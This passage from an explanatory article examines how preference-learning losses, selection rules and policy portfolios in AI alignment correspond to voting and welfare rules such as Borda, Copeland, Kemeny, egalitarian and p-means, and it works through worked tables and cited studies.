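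3. Count a response's comparison with itself as a tie. A response with reward t then has a predicted average win rate of f(t), the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all z. This function is the same for every response, and it always rises with t. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

We can try this on the worked table from the previous section by treating A, B, C and D as four responses to one prompt and the five stakeholders as raters.

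| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average win rate | 60% | 73% | 53% | 13% |
| Best-fitting reward (A set to 0) | 0 | 0.48 | −0.23 | −1.82 |
| Head-to-head majority wins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward even though three of the five raters prefer A to B. The fitted rewards predict that 62% of raters would prefer B to A, but only 40% do. This mismatch remains even when the loss is fully minimized, because one number per response can't reproduce all six comparisons. Minimizing the loss matches only each response's average across its comparisons.

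Halpern and colleagues trace the proof's central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to training from human feedback. They point out that using a different loss on different data would implement a different rule. If people rate responses and the reward model minimises the squared error, each response's reward approaches its mean rating. This is the utilitarian rule, which picks A in this example.

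Training follows Copeland's rule if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this because they regard disagreement among raters as noise. Each P(y, z) then becomes 1 if most raters prefer y and 0 if most prefer z, so the average in step 2 becomes the share of head-to-head votes that y wins. This share is y's Copeland score, and A has the highest. No finite reward predicts a win rate of 100%, so A's reward would grow without limit. The version of the loss that Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse prevents this by adding a small penalty on large rewards, which preserves the order.

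With only a few raters per comparison, the result lies between the two rules. For example, a developer might draw a new odd-sized panel for each comparison from a large population that splits in the same proportions as the five raters. B still gets the highest reward with panels of nine, but A overtakes it with panels of eleven. A decision about the labelling budget can therefore unintentionally change the voting rule.

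Further training then turns the rewards into behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

probability under the starting model × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the starting model gives all four responses the same probability, then B rises to 45% and A to 28% with β = 1. With β = 5, B reaches 90% and A falls to 8%. A narrow Borda lead can become near-total dominance.

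The proof also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. Real reward models compute rewards from a response's features, so changing one reward changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the trained model can then contradict even a unanimous preference. They study reward models that compute a weighted sum of features. In their counterexample, every rater prefers one response to a near-copy of it. The preferred response has slightly less of the first feature and more of the second, by an even smaller amount. Comparisons between responses that differ much more force the first feature's weight to be positive, and the preferred response ends up with the lower reward. The theorem covers all the usual convex losses, including Bradley–Terry. Perfect unanimity is rare in real data, and real reward models usually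 adjust their features during training too. Still, the result means that a loss that corresponds to a sound voting rule when rewards are independent need not follow that rule once the reward model has to generalise.

### Losses that follow other rules

Once researchers saw the loss as a voting rule, some set out to replace it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents losses for the Copeland rule and the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. In the worked example, the order A, B, C, D contradicts 7 of the raters' 30 judgements and B, A, C, D contradicts 8, so the Kemeny rule puts A first.

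Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the cost of a wrongly ordered pair keeps growing with the gap in rewards. The "soft Kemeny" loss puts a ceiling on it:

σ(−(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other response) / τ)

As τ shrinks towards zero, the loss on each judgement approaches 1 if the rewards contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average loss therefore approaches the share of contradicted judgements, which the Kemeny rule minimises. The "soft Copeland" loss uses a different S-shaped curve and adds a small penalty on large gaps.

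An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, each with its own free reward. When the simulated raters came from a mixture of groups, the Bradley–Terry loss often missed the Condorcet winner. The soft Kemeny loss always found it, and the soft Copeland loss found it when the majorities were stable.

The soft Copeland loss is less closely linked to the Copeland rule than its name suggests. The theorem behind the link counts wins by the reward model's scores rather than by the raters' majorities. If the S-curve becomes a step, the soft Copeland loss also becomes a rescaled count of contradicted judgements, so it favours the same ranking as the soft Kemeny loss. The Kemeny and Copeland rules both pick the Condorcet winner if there is one, but they can differ when majorities form a cycle.

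Both losses have curves that are almost flat for pairs with a large gap in the wrong direction, so training gets little signal to correct its worst mistakes. An and colleagues make claims only about the ideal minimum, not about whether training reaches it. An and Du (2026) warn in a wider review, *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that soft constraints of this kind can fail silently.

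Ge and colleagues use a stricter rule, which considers only rankings that their weighted-feature reward model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, the rule puts the response with the highest possible Copeland score first, then does the same for second place, and so on. The resulting ranking agrees with every majority vote whenever the model can produce a ranking that does. But the rule requires solving a series of optimisation problems, so a developer can't simply substitute it for the loss in ordinary training.

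*Nash learning from human feedback* does not use a reward model. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium in game theory, not to the Nash rule.) It treats training as a contest between two models, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The aim is to find the model with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a single prompt, this model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. If three responses beat each other in a symmetrical cycle, it gives each one a third of the time.

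All of these methods use comparisons that no longer show who made them. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) show in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* what information this loses. Suppose a population is split evenly between two parties. One values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pooled comparison splits evenly, so the developer can't tell from the data that B is a compromise. If the developer records which party each comparison came from and fits a reward function for each party, the egalitarian rule picks B, which gives both parties 0.5. The Nash rule also picks B, because the products of the two parties' values are 0, 0.25 and 0. The three responses still tie under the utilitarian rule.

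Zhong and colleagues turn this into a two-stage training method. The first stage fits a reward function for each party while pooling information across parties about which features matter. The second searches for the single policy with the highest Nash, egalitarian or utilitarian welfare. Because the fitted rewards are uncertain, each policy is scored using the least favourable rewards consistent with the data.

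They prove that the resulting loss of welfare shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per party, provided that raters are honest, the data cover the relevant responses and the reward model has the right form. But comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the developer has to set the zero point by adding a constant. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this constant can affect which policy wins. This is the same benchmark problem that the Nash rule has at selection, but here it arises in the training objective.

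Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier method, *MaxMin-RLHF*, that learns the groups from the data. They simulated a majority that wanted positive film reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. After ordinary training on the pooled comparisons, a small language model wrote very positive text and ignored length. They also proved a lower bound on how much a group loses under a single reward model, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls.

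Their alternative sorts the comparisons into groups, fits a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. *MPO* (2025) states that competing objectives make this training unstable and that using several reward models takes a lot of computation. It proposes training a model for each preference and mixing the finished models, which moves part of the aggregation out of the loss.

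### What selection can and cannot change

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which selection would come too late. A company trains a chatbot to advise American students on college applications. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poorer families. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose information that could determine whether they can afford college.

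Now suppose the company switches to the egalitarian rule when it chooses a checkpoint. The candidates might mention the grant in 1%, 2% and 3% of relevant conversations. Under the egalitarian rule, the company picks the 3% checkpoint, but none of the candidates mentions the grant whenever a student needs it. The company can only choose from the models it trained, so a Borda-like training loss limits how egalitarian the result can be.

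Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimate what such a pool might be missing. They took real choices between language-model responses by 2,387 people, fitted a preference formula for each person, and calculated how well different training objectives would serve everyone. They counted a person as harmed if a random choice between the two responses would serve that person better. Ordinary pooled training and maximising total welfare both harmed some people. Adding a minimum level of welfare for each person removed all harm beyond that level, but it lowered the average because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to accommodate. These results are calculations on a simplified model with 15 features, not tests of retrained chatbots.

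Their mathematics also suggests a way to build a better pool. They prove that the best model with such a minimum also maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The right weights are hard to know in advance, so a developer could train several models with different weights on each group and let the selection rule choose among them. Retraining with only a new random seed keeps the original weights, so it is less likely to produce the missing compromise.

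Aggregating at selection makes the rule easier to recognise and change. The rule inside the loss depends on how the developer pairs up responses, how many raters judge each pair and which rewards the network can represent, and few people would recognise those decisions as a voting rule. At selection, the rule is a formula applied to a table of scores, so anyone with the table can replace the sum with the minimum and see which model wins. Changing the rule in the loss means retraining the model, and perhaps collecting new data, since pooled comparisons don't show which group made them.

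Selection also evaluates the finished model directly. Even if a reward model ranks responses exactly as the developer intended, optimising against it in further training can produce a model that behaves differently. Halpern and colleagues stress that good aggregation in the reward model doesn't guarantee good aggregation in the final model.

### Voting over every possible policy

One response to a limited pool is to vote on everything that developers could have put in it. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) do this in *Policy Aggregation* for reinforcement learning problems with a finite set of situations and actions. There are infinitely many policies if a policy can act at random, so they measure the volume of the set of policies that a stakeholder ranks below a given one, rather than counting them.

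They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible lists of frequencies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and each point in the shape is a policy. A stakeholder's value for a policy is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so a flat cut through the policy's point separates the policies the stakeholder likes less from those they like more. The share of the shape's volume on the less-liked side replaces the number of models ranked below. The policy's Borda score is the sum of these shares over all stakeholders.

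In a small example, an assistant can answer in three styles, and each of three users dislikes a different one. A policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so the set of all policies forms a triangle. The user who dislikes the first style prefers an even mix to every policy that uses that style more than a third of the time. Those policies form a smaller triangle with sides two thirds as long, which covers four ninths of the area, so by symmetry each user prefers the even mix to 44% of all policies. No policy gives all three users a higher share, because any other policy uses at least one style more than a third of the time.

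The *max-quantile* rule applies the egalitarian rule to shares of volume, picking the policy with the highest minimum share across stakeholders. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every stakeholder a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many stakeholders there are. A finite pool offers no such guarantee. If it contains two models and two stakeholders rank them in opposite orders, one stakeholder gets their last choice whichever model is selected.

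The researchers tried several rules on a simulated inspector who could visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one set-up, five stakeholders each cared about a different warehouse. In another, ten stakeholders each cared about a random selection of warehouses. After choosing the policies, they put each stakeholder's results on a scale from that stakeholder's worst possible outcome to their best.

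| Rule | Inequality (Gini), five stakeholders | Geometric mean, five stakeholders | Inequality (Gini), ten stakeholders | Geometric mean, ten stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda by volume | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The volume-based rules did much better, but the comparison favours them. The researchers gave the stakeholders reward scales of very different sizes, and the utilitarian and egalitarian rules used those raw numbers. Rescaling everyone's results before choosing, rather than afterwards, would probably have narrowed the gap. The experiment mainly shows how badly sums and minimums can perform when the scales aren't comparable. The volume-based rules avoid this problem because they use only each stakeholder's ranking of the policies.

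Voting over all policies also prevents a developer from helping a favourite by adding a weak candidate, as adding model D helped B in the previous section. But regions of equal volume get equal weight, even if they contain only policies that nobody would train, so the result depends on how the space is measured.

Computing a rule over all policies is also difficult. For plurality, which is trivial with a finite pool, even finding a roughly good answer is intractable in the worst case. For a problem with 243 situations and six actions, the researchers used integer programming to compute some of the other rules and 500,000 random policies to estimate volumes. A language model has far too many possible prompts and responses for these methods, so the finite pool remains the practical option for a chatbot.

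### By prompt or by model

The Bradley–Terry loss also aggregates preferences between responses to individual prompts, while selection aggregates preferences between whole models. Aggregating across users before prompts can give a different result from doing the reverse, even if all the preferences stay the same. In this example, five users compare models X and Y on three prompts, and each user favours the model they prefer on most prompts.

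| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Favourite model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| User 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| User 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| User 4 | X | X | X | X |
| User 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | X | X | X | Y |

X wins every prompt by three votes to two, but Y wins the vote between models by three to two. This is *Ostrogorski's paradox*. According to Drutman's *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described it in 1976 and named it after Moisey Ostrogorski, who had warned about mixing separate issues in a single contest.

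The two methods choose different models because some users prefer their favorite on more prompts than others do. Users 4 and 5 prefer X on all three prompts, while users 1 to 3 prefer Y on two of the three. Counting by prompt includes the minority preferences of users 1 to 3, which brings X to nine of the fifteen comparisons. Voting between models discards those preferences. If every preference matters equally, X gives more total satisfaction, so a utilitarian would favor counting by prompt. A majoritarian could reply that the company will deploy only one model and most users would rather have Y.

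The strict form of the paradox, in which the losing side wins every issue, is probably rare. According to *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, its probability is below 2% with three issues and a large electorate, and close to zero with four. On a test set with hundreds of prompts, the losing model would have to win every prompt, which is hard to do. A model could more easily win most of the prompts and still lose the vote between models.

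*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes and describes two conditions that rule out the reversal if all users give the prompts the same relative importance. One is that the majority on every prompt is at least three quarters, whereas in the table it is only 60%. The other is that the prompts can be ordered so that each user switches sides at most once. For example, the prompts might run from technical to conversational, with some users preferring X up to a certain point and Y after it, and others the reverse. With only two finished models, a developer can simply count the votes both ways.

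Training methods also differ on this point. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, with two responses per prompt, ordinary pooled training has the same average effect on each person's welfare as picking a random rater for each prompt and following their choice. Their result assumes that preferences fit a linear formula and that training prompts resemble those in use. Pooled training therefore gives a minority some influence on every prompt. Like a majority vote, though, it ignores how much is at stake, so a few people with a strong preference can lose heavily to a majority with a weak one, as in the Pell Grant example. Nash learning averages win rates over both people and prompts, so it would prefer X to Y in the table.

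The same question arises with scores. Suppose two users score models P and Q on two prompts.

| | Prompt 1: user 1, user 2 | Prompt 2: user 1, user 2 | Average: user 1, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Model Q | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

The egalitarian rule picks P if we average each user's scores first, because the lowest average is 5 for P and 4 for Q. If we apply the rule to each prompt separately, it picks Q, because the lowest score on each prompt is 0 for P and 4 for Q. The Nash rule also switches from P to Q, because its products are 25 for P and 16 for Q on the averages, but 0 and 16 on each prompt. The utilitarian rule picks P either way, because the scores total 20 for P and 16 for Q whether we add them by user or by prompt.

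For the egalitarian and Nash rules, the switch always goes in this direction. The lowest of several averages can't be smaller than the average of the lowest scores, so averaging first never lowers a model's score. The difference is large when different users get the low score on different prompts, as with P. If user 1 instead got 10 and user 2 got 0 on both prompts, both methods would give the model a lowest score of 0.

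Zhong and colleagues average over prompts before they apply a welfare function. An ordinary score table also combines prompts, because each cell summarises how well a model serves a stakeholder overall. This is reasonable if a good answer to one question makes up for a bad answer to another, but it is harder to defend if user 2's bad answer was about a dangerous combination of medicines and the good one was about a recipe. A developer who doesn't want good answers to offset bad ones can give the score table a row for every pair of user and prompt. The egalitarian rule then picks Q, although with so many rows a single careless rating could decide the outcome.

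## When must different rules choose the same model, and what can disagreement cost?

If every stakeholder gives their highest score to the same model, every rule described so far picks it, apart from a possible tie under approval voting. No rival can have a higher sum, product or minimum score, and the model comes first on every ballot. Weaker conditions still force large families of rules, though not all rules, to choose the same model.

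Suppose two stakeholders give one model scores of 4 and 2, and another model scores of 1 and 3, so they disagree about which is better. Sorted from lowest to highest, the first model's scores are 2 and 4 and the second's are 1 and 3, so the first is ahead in both places. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how ignoring who gave each score settles some conflicts. A welfare function is *symmetric* if it depends only on the scores and not on who gave them. Every symmetric function that rises with the scores ranks the first model higher, even a function that uses only each model's highest score.

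Voting rules can still choose the other model. If three stakeholders score model X at 2, 3 and 10 and model Y at 3, 4 and 1, X's scores sorted from lowest to highest (2, 3, 10) are at least as high as Y's (1, 3, 4) in every place, but two of the three stakeholders prefer Y, so a majority vote chooses Y.

### Comparing running totals

A weaker condition compares running totals of each model's scores, added one at a time from lowest to highest. The first total is the lowest score, which the egalitarian rule uses, and the last is the sum of all the scores, which the utilitarian rule uses. One model *Lorenz-dominates* another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. Economists call this generalised Lorenz dominance because the original Lorenz curve, used to show income inequality, plots shares of the total instead.

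These are the running totals for the four-model table, plus a row for a version in which A's three supporters give it 9 instead of 10.

| | Lowest score | Two lowest | Three lowest | Four lowest | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| Model B | 3 | 10 | 17 | 24 | 31 |
| Model C | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Model D | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Model A with 9s | 1 | 3 | 12 | 21 | 30 |

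B and C both dominate D. A trails B on the first four totals and leads only on the last, so A wins only under welfare functions close to the plain sum. With the 9s, A trails B on all five totals, so even the utilitarian rule picks B.

The general theorem concerns welfare functions that are symmetric, increasing and inequality-averse, meaning that an order-preserving transfer from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one never lowers welfare. If one model Lorenz-dominates another, every such function ranks it at least as high. The reason is easiest to see for generalised Gini welfare, with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w₅ ≥ 0 on the sorted scores. If T₁ to T₅ are the running totals, we can write the weighted sum as

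welfare = (w₁ − w₂)T₁ + (w₂ − w₃)T₂ + (w₃ − w₄)T₃ + (w₄ − w₅)T₄ + w₅T₅

No multiplier is negative, so raising a running total can't lower welfare. The p-means with p up to 1 have no fixed weights, but under them a point gained at a low score always counts at least as much as one gained at a high score, so the theorem covers them too.

Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) describe how economists developed this criterion. Anthony Atkinson published the first version in 1970, for welfare functions that add up a term for each person. Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett removed that restriction in 1973, and Shorrocks extended the criterion in 1983 to distributions with different totals, which is the version needed for a score table.

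The condition assumes very little about fairness. It is the smallest consistent way of comparing options that respects both improvements for everyone and transfers from better-off to worse-off people, according to Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013) in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*.

If the running totals cross, some of these welfare functions must disagree about the pair, because the sum of the k lowest scores is itself one of them. Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, therefore restrict the welfare function further when the curves cross. Michailidis and colleagues give the example of (8, 0) against (3, 4). The running totals are 0 and 8 for (8, 0) and 3 and 7 for (3, 4), so neither dominates, and the test doesn't eliminate (8, 0) even though it gives one person nothing. More generally, no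 model can dominate one with a strictly higher sum, so this test never eliminates a unique utilitarian winner.

The p-means are only part of the family, and they can all favor the same model even when the totals cross. Suppose one model scores (3, 3, 9) and another scores (2, 5, 6). The second has the higher sum of the two lowest scores, 7 to 6, but the first has the higher p-mean at every p up to 1.

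Lorenz dominance can eliminate nearly all of a pool of candidates. In an example from Perny and colleagues, the policies divide a fixed number of points between two objectives in every possible way. With 1,023 points there are 1,024 policies, and none is better than another on both objectives. Only the two that split the points 511 to 512 survive the Lorenz test. But Perny and colleagues also construct a problem in which every policy survives.

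Michailidis and colleagues compared Pareto and Lorenz dominance on a simulated transport line in Xi'an, China. They divided the city into two to ten groups by house price and scored each line by how much of each group's travel demand it served. A learning method that looked for Pareto-undominated policies kept fewer than ten with two or three groups, but more than sixty with ten groups. Their basic Lorenz method kept fewer than ten for every number of groups, though one variant of it kept many once there were more than six groups. These counts include only the policies each method learned, so they don't measure exactly how many good policies exist.

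Sometimes one option dominates all the others, so every rule in the family chooses it. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) proves this for a class of problems of dividing desirable and undesirable items, where each extra item changes a person's utility by −1, 0 or a fixed amount c. Under a further condition on how items combine, every leximin allocation Lorenz-dominates the rest. No such theorem applies to a pool of finished models, which contains whatever the developer happened to train.

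Majority rule still chooses A in the version with the 9s, even though every symmetric, increasing, inequality-averse welfare function ranks A below B. Stakeholders 1 to 3 prefer A, so it is still the Condorcet winner. With two models and an odd number of stakeholders, the utilitarian rule chooses A if the mean of the individual score differences (A minus B) is positive, while majority rule chooses A if the median is positive. Here the differences are 2, 2, 2, −5 and −2, so the mean is −0.2 and the median is 2. The two rules agree unless the gains and losses are lopsided enough to put the mean and the median on opposite sides of zero.

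### When agreement is likely

We can treat each score as the sum of general quality, which everyone values equally, and personal taste. If one model's lead in general quality is larger than any difference taste can make, everyone ranks it first.

A smaller lead is enough for the inequality-averse welfare functions. If a model's lowest score is higher than a rival's mean, it Lorenz-dominates that rival, because the average of its k lowest scores can't be below its lowest score, and the average of the rival's k lowest scores can't be above the rival's mean. C passes this test against D, because C's lowest score is 5 and D's mean is 3.6. The running totals show that B also dominates D, but B fails this quick test, which is stricter than necessary.

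Correlation between stakeholders' scores has a similar effect. If the scores rise and fall together from one model to the next, a model that is good for the worst-off person tends to have a high mean as well. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) studies this for a decision-maker and the people its decisions affect. It distinguishes aligned cases, in which both sides benefit from the same outcomes, from misaligned ones, in which their interests conflict. Rules conflict most sharply in misaligned cases, when helping one stakeholder means hurting another.

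The number of models in the pool also affects how often the rules agree, and the size of this effect depends on the number of stakeholders. Suppose every score is an independent random number between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely. With two stakeholders and two models, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules pick the same model five times out of six, or about 83% of the time. With two stakeholders and a very large pool, the rate falls only to about 79% (π/4 in the limit).

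With a very large number of stakeholders, though, a model's lowest score is almost unrelated to its mean, and the two rules agree about as often as they would by chance, which is half the time with two models and a tenth of the time with ten. Real stakeholders usually share some tastes, so the rules should agree more often than this, but they could agree less often if stakeholders' interests are opposed.

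### What the wrong rule costs

The winner can change even when the choice makes little difference. In the four-model table, the choice switches from A to B as p falls past about 0.73. At the switch, the two models have the same p-mean, so by that measure it doesn't matter which one the developer picks. Picking the wrong model lowers the p-mean only when p is away from that point.

One way to measure the loss is to divide a model's p-mean by the best p-mean in the pool for the same p.

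| | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = minus infinity | Lowest at any p up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 77% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 94% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Model C | 76% | 85% | 100% | 76% |
| Model D | 55% | 59% | 40% | 40% |

A developer with no idea which p is right could choose C, which achieves at least about 76% of the best value for any p. A achieves only 20% in the worst case. By this measure A is worse than D, which no rule considered so far would choose.

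C's lowest score is 5, so its p-mean is never below 5. The best p-mean in the pool is never above 6.6, the highest mean, so C always achieves at least 5/6.6, or about 76%, of the best p-mean. In any pool, dividing the highest minimum by the highest mean gives the fraction of the best p-mean that the egalitarian winner is sure to achieve. If those two numbers are close, the choice of p-mean can't matter much.

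B achieves at least 94% for every p between about −2.2 and 1, so C isn't the obvious compromise. B's worst case falls below C's only if the developer considers values of p below about −7, where welfare is close to the lowest score. Someone who cares about the worst-off but would accept a small loss to them for a large gain to others has good reason to prefer B.

These percentages are also meaningful only if the scores have a meaningful zero. Adding 10 points to every score would change nothing about the models, but it would raise A's share under the egalitarian rule from 20% to 73%, because A's lowest score would be 11 against a best of 15.

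A small loss in welfare can also come with a large change for particular people. At the switch between A and B, the p-mean doesn't change, but stakeholder 4 goes from 2 to 7 and stakeholders 1, 2 and 3 each lose 3 points. A symmetric welfare function is designed to give the same value regardless of who gains and who loses, but the people affected will care which they are.

In some problems, no single choice is good for both the total and the worst-off. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2023) describes one about where to build facilities. In a concrete version, 10,000 towns are each 100 units of distance from a central point, and building a clinic costs 1 unit. The planner wants to minimise the building cost plus either the total distance people travel or the longest distance anyone travels.

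Opening a clinic in every town and at the centre gives the lowest total cost, 10,001. Opening only the one at the centre gives the lowest cost for the worst-off town, 101. But each plan costs about a hundred times the minimum by the other measure, and every plan in between costs at least 49 times the minimum by one of the two.

### A few models that cover every p

If no single model does well at every p, a small set of models might include a good one for each p. In the four-model table, a developer who keeps both B and C always has a model that achieves at least 94% of the best p-mean. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, call such a set a *portfolio*. A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every p up to 1, at least one policy in it achieves at least a share α of the best possible p-mean. They prove that such a portfolio can be small, roughly as follows.

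1. For any fixed policy, the p-mean never falls as p rises. A's p-mean, for example, climbs from 1.00 at minus infinity to 6.60 at p = 1.
2. The best attainable p-mean therefore never falls either. It always lies between the smallest and largest possible rewards, so over the whole range it can grow by at most κ, the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest.
3. Take the policy that is best at some p. At a higher p its own value is at least as high as before, so it still achieves a share α of the best value until that best value has grown by a factor of 1/α.
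4. At that point, add the policy that is now best, and repeat. Each policy covers growth by a factor of 1/α, and the total growth is at most κ.

The number of policies needed is therefore at most ln κ / ln(1/α), rounded up. If the largest reward is ten times the smallest and the target is 90%, 22 policies are enough. The formula doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders. The bound is pessimistic because the number needed depends on how much the best p-mean grows, and in the four-model table it grows only from 5 to 6.6. With 6.6/5 in place of κ, the formula gives three policies.

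The proof requires strictly positive rewards, since κ is otherwise infinite. It works whether the p-mean is applied to the stakeholders' average rewards or applied to each run and then averaged.

In practice, the hard part is finding the points at which to add a policy. Checking the best value at a new p may require training a new policy, so the algorithm uses a *line search* that repeatedly halves an interval. Here is how it runs on the four-model table with a target of 90%.

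With five stakeholders, the search can start at p = −15.3, where the p-mean is within 10% of the lowest score. C has the highest p-mean there, 5, so it enters the portfolio. The algorithm then looks for how far p can rise before C is no longer good enough. At p = 1 the best value is 6.6, and C falls short of 90% of that, 5.94. The algorithm tries the midpoint, −7.1, where C is still the best model, and moves the left end of the interval there. It does the same at the next midpoint, −3.1.

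The next midpoint is −1.03, where B achieves 5.51. To move the left end again, C would have to reach the square root of 0.9, or about 95%, of that value, which is 5.23. C falls short, so the right end moves to −1.03 instead. But C does reach 90% of B's value, which is 4.96. The search stops there, with C shown to be good enough for every p up to −1.03.

B enters the portfolio at that point. A second search stops near p = 0, where B is still best and gets added again, and a third reaches p = 1. The final portfolio is B and C. A wins at p = 1 but never enters, because B achieves 94% there.

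Under the stricter test, the best value must grow by at least a factor of 1/√α before the algorithm adds a new policy, except possibly at the end. This prevents the algorithm from adding policies too close together, but it roughly doubles the bound on the number of policies.

### Three tests of small portfolios

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on three problems, each with a finite set of policies prepared in advance, so the tests resemble choosing a finished model.

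The first was a simulated disaster in which an agency chose from 10,000 policies for dividing aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods. The clusters differed in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. The second used real data on 2,100 people in a health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends automated voice messages to mothers. Health workers can phone only some participants each week, and the 200 candidate policies gave priority to different social groups. The third was a simulated taxi that served four routes on a small grid and could carry only one passenger at a time.

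The table shows the lowest share of the best p-mean that each portfolio achieved at any value of p. The researchers estimated this share by checking many values of p.

| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 | |
| 7 | | 1.000 | |
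| 8 | | | 0.87 |
| 10 | | | 0.99 |

In the health programme, a single policy lost less than 8% whatever p was, so disagreement about p mattered little by this measure. It seems to matter more for disaster aid, but the figure of 0.706 overstates how much. Kim and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation. It starts at a very low p, then tries p = 1, and then keeps splitting whichever interval looks worst covered. Its first disaster policy alone achieved 0.885, and its first health policy achieved 0.938. At least one disaster policy therefore loses no more than about 12% at any p. The main algorithm probably missed that policy because it starts at a higher p when its target is low.

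Five disaster policies drawn at random from the pool scored only 0.627 on average. Two policies that were each best for a randomly chosen p scored 0.890, almost as high as the algorithm's two. Adding more random values of p did not raise the score further, while the algorithm reached 1.000 with five policies.

In the taxi results, larger portfolios sometimes did worse than smaller ones. This is partly because the algorithm builds each portfolio separately for a different target, so a larger one may not contain all the policies in a smaller one. That can't explain why the portfolio of eight achieved only 0.87 against a target of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute this shortfall to randomness in the learning algorithm and the difficulty of finding optimal policies.

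The paper doesn't discuss the earlier fall from 0.66 to 0.61, but the method that needs less computation produced the same two figures. That method keeps its first policy when it adds a second, and with exact values, adding a policy can't make a set do worse. So this fall probably also reflects noisy estimates or imperfect optimisation. The theorem guarantees good coverage only if the algorithm can identify the best policy at each p.

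The health results also show that a high share can leave out differences that matter. One portfolio of three policies, built for a target of 60%, affected age and education groups quite differently. A programme manager might reasonably care about those differences even if the p-means were nearly equal.

### Disagreement about whom to favour

All the p-means treat stakeholders alike and differ only in how much weight they give to low scores. People can also disagree about which stakeholders or qualities deserve more weight, and many more models are needed to cover that disagreement.

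Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025) prove bounds for both kinds of disagreement in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*. They work with costs, so lower numbers are better. For any family of objectives that moves steadily from the total cost to the largest individual cost, the required portfolio grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. The total of N costs is at most N times the largest, so the argument about fixed factors applies here too. For all weighted sums, their bound grows exponentially with the number of groups, and they show that this is unavoidable without further assumptions.

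In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) tested portfolios of language models for weighted sums of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In a mathematics task that traded helpfulness against brevity, a single model scored up to about 8% below a model optimised for the weights in question, and a portfolio of two scored up to about 2% below. When the trade-off was between helpfulness and safety, the gap was up to 44% with one model and about 5% with two. These percentages depend on where the researchers placed zero when they rescaled the rewards.

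In a test with more qualities, the researchers started with 19 measures of a response and built portfolios of models using only the four that overlapped least. Across weightings of those four, a portfolio of two models lost up to 18% and a portfolio of five lost up to 7%. Across weightings of all 19 measures, the same portfolios lost only moderately more, which suggests that most of the other 15 correlated with the four closely enough to need few models of their own.

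## Did the choice change when researchers changed the rule?

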